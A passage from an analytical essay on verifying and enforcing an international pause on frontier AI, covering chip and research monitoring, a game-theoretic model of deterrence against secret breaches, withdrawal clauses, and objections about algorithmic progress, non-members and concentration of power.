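Research is harder still to inspect, because much of it leaves little physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight are for detecting secret projects, twelve for overseeing organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models or methods from spreading. Some have long precedents. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and a US programme that rewards people who report financial fraud has paid out more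 than $2 billion since 2010.

| What governments want to confirm | What they could do now | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| New chips go to declared sites | Monitor the few factories that make them | Detailed rules for tracking and custody |
| Known chips do only permitted work | Station inspectors at the site or turn the chips off | Secure monitoring that lets permitted work continue |
| No large data centre is undeclared | Use satellites, sales records and informants | Reliable ways to find smaller sites |
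| Nobody is doing banned research | Interview researchers, reward whistleblowers, gather intelligence | Automated review of code and of the work that AI models do |

Automated review might also ease the security problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it found a violation. Both governments would first have to trust the system, which could make mistakes or be tricked. Neither would be likely to accept a system the other had built alone.

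### How much monitoring a pause needs

None of these methods would catch every breach. Gan works out how good they need to be for two countries that agree to a 36-month pause, one of them six months behind the other. In this example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race.

Suppose monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month, and the victim has a response window of *w* months. A secret advance then goes unnoticed for the whole window with probability *e*⁻ᵐʷ. A country that its rival catches in time gets 1.0, because the rival starts racing too. A country that escapes gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

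2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2*e*⁻ᵐʷ

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence is therefore 0.383/*w*, which rises as the window gets shorter.

There is also a maximum *m*, because monitoring uses up resources. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a mutual pause raises it by only 1.5 compared with a race, so neither will agree to an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum and maximum are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

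At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time a follower six months behind needs to catch a leader that has stopped. The follower has been learning from the leader's advances, so its progress slows as the gap closes and it has less left to learn. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. The window falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, halfway through the planned pause, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the pause.

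| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The victim needs an extra month to respond | 14.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | It can't start |
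| The two are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | It can't start |
| The two are equal, and a twelve-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most when the rivals are close. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Halving that cost reduces the window the countries need to 3.45 months, making a pause possible.

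In this model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap the production of AI chips. If the cap stopped computing power from growing, the window would stay the same length throughout the pause. The cap would need the consent of both governments, and chipmakers would presumably oppose it.

In Gan's example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would at the start have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time. Cheating would leave a country worse off on average, but an attempt would still succeed about two times in three. Governments that fear a decisive defeat may well insist on something like a 90 percent chance of catching a breach within the 12 months. That would take six times as much monitoring and impose a burden of 5.2 on each country, more than the pause's value of 1.5.

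The threat to respond also has to be credible. After discovering a breach, the victim can restart its own programme, which is worth 1.0 in the example, or go on waiting, which is worth 0.6. Restarting is worth more, so the threat is credible. But the value of restarting depends on how dangerous a race is, and with the other inputs unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice once a race has more than about a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A rival that knows this can cheat without fearing a response, so even perfect monitoring will not deter it.

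In Gan's simulation, which is based on the AI Futures Project's estimates, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than join such a race, so its threat to race if another country defects is not credible, and the countries would have to get through the first six months without a working deterrent. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the pause is then sustainable until month 10.4.

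If breaking out alone is just as dangerous as racing, a state has little temptation to cheat, so others don't need to deter it by threatening to race. That threat is needed but not credible when breaking out alone seems fairly safe and a race seems very dangerous. This can happen if a government trusts its own developers but thinks competition would make them careless.

These dates all depend on numbers Gan invented, so they are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The model includes the resource cost of monitoring but not the danger of revealing secrets to a rival. If that danger raised the cost of monitoring by three quarters, the pause could not start. Even a sustainable pause might not happen, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

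The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the particular numbers, is that two countries can have less time to answer a breach even if the gap in their capabilities stays the same. So an agreement that fixes its inspection standards at the start will probably become too weak.

### Leaving the agreement

A government may also leave openly. Finke assumes a limit on training compute much like MIRI's, with China and the NATO countries as members, and recommends a term of five years. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

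Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The figure is based on a scenario in which a non-member that had been far behind has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the exit clause.

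MIRI's draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. The state would also have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it could still face military action afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. A small country might accept this under pressure, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips just when it had decided it needed them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

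A notice period restrains only a state willing to observe it. Finke recognizes this and expects that, unless members can shut down one another's chips, a great power's main reason to comply will be to avoid damage to its reputation. That is a weak reason, because a government that expects a decisive lead may care little about its reputation.

Members could instead give each other the means to respond to a breach. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. These would make a breach much less attractive. But each government would also be giving its main rival the power to shut down part of its economy, which the rival could use in a war or a trade dispute as well as after a breach. Scher and colleagues left such devices out of their draft.

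A short exit period gives a government less reason to cheat, because it can leave lawfully, and gives its rivals some warning. Fixed terms carry a different risk, because companies that expect the limit to end in five years can spend the final year preparing to race.

### Objections and replies

Scher considers data centres that inspectors don't know about the hardest problem in enforcing limits on research. The usual reply is that frontier AI also needs people with rare skills, who are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so governments could keep track of many of them, and staff might expose a large secret project. This reply depends on people doing the research, and it gets weaker as AI takes over the work, because a project that needs only chips has fewer people who might talk. MIRI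 judged in August 2025 that existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. Thirteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. An agreement signed now would probably have to include monitoring of what people do with existing models, which MIRI had hoped to avoid.

Better algorithms are a problem even if nobody hides anything. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in December 2026 could match one of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is roughly what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. In a little over four more years, developers could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today with one of 10²² FLOP, which wouldn't require permission.

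MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the higher figure would stretch those four years to about 42, but the slowdown might not be proportional. An earlier MIRI study found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, and a single invention, the transformer, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of seven. The restrictions would probably delay progress considerably, though nobody can say by how much, and governments would have to enforce limits on research as well as hardware.

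The agreement also has to deal with countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They would let members buy chips and deny them to non-members. Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol suggests this could work, and the threat is stronger here because non-members would find it very hard to make advanced chips themselves. Force is a much less convincing backup, because a strike on a nuclear-armed non-member could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

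Some people worry more about who would be in charge than about who stays out. The agreement would give two governments control over the most powerful computers in the world, along with lists of researchers and a reason to watch them. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This should persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is near, but it has little force for the accelerationists who, Semafor reports, dismiss the danger behind Plan A. To them, the agreement would create a concentration of power to prevent an imaginary one. MIRI proposes narrow powers, shared control and openness as safeguards. Shared control would do something to stop the United States and China from abusing the system against each other, but much less to protect their own citizens or the countries without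 a vote.
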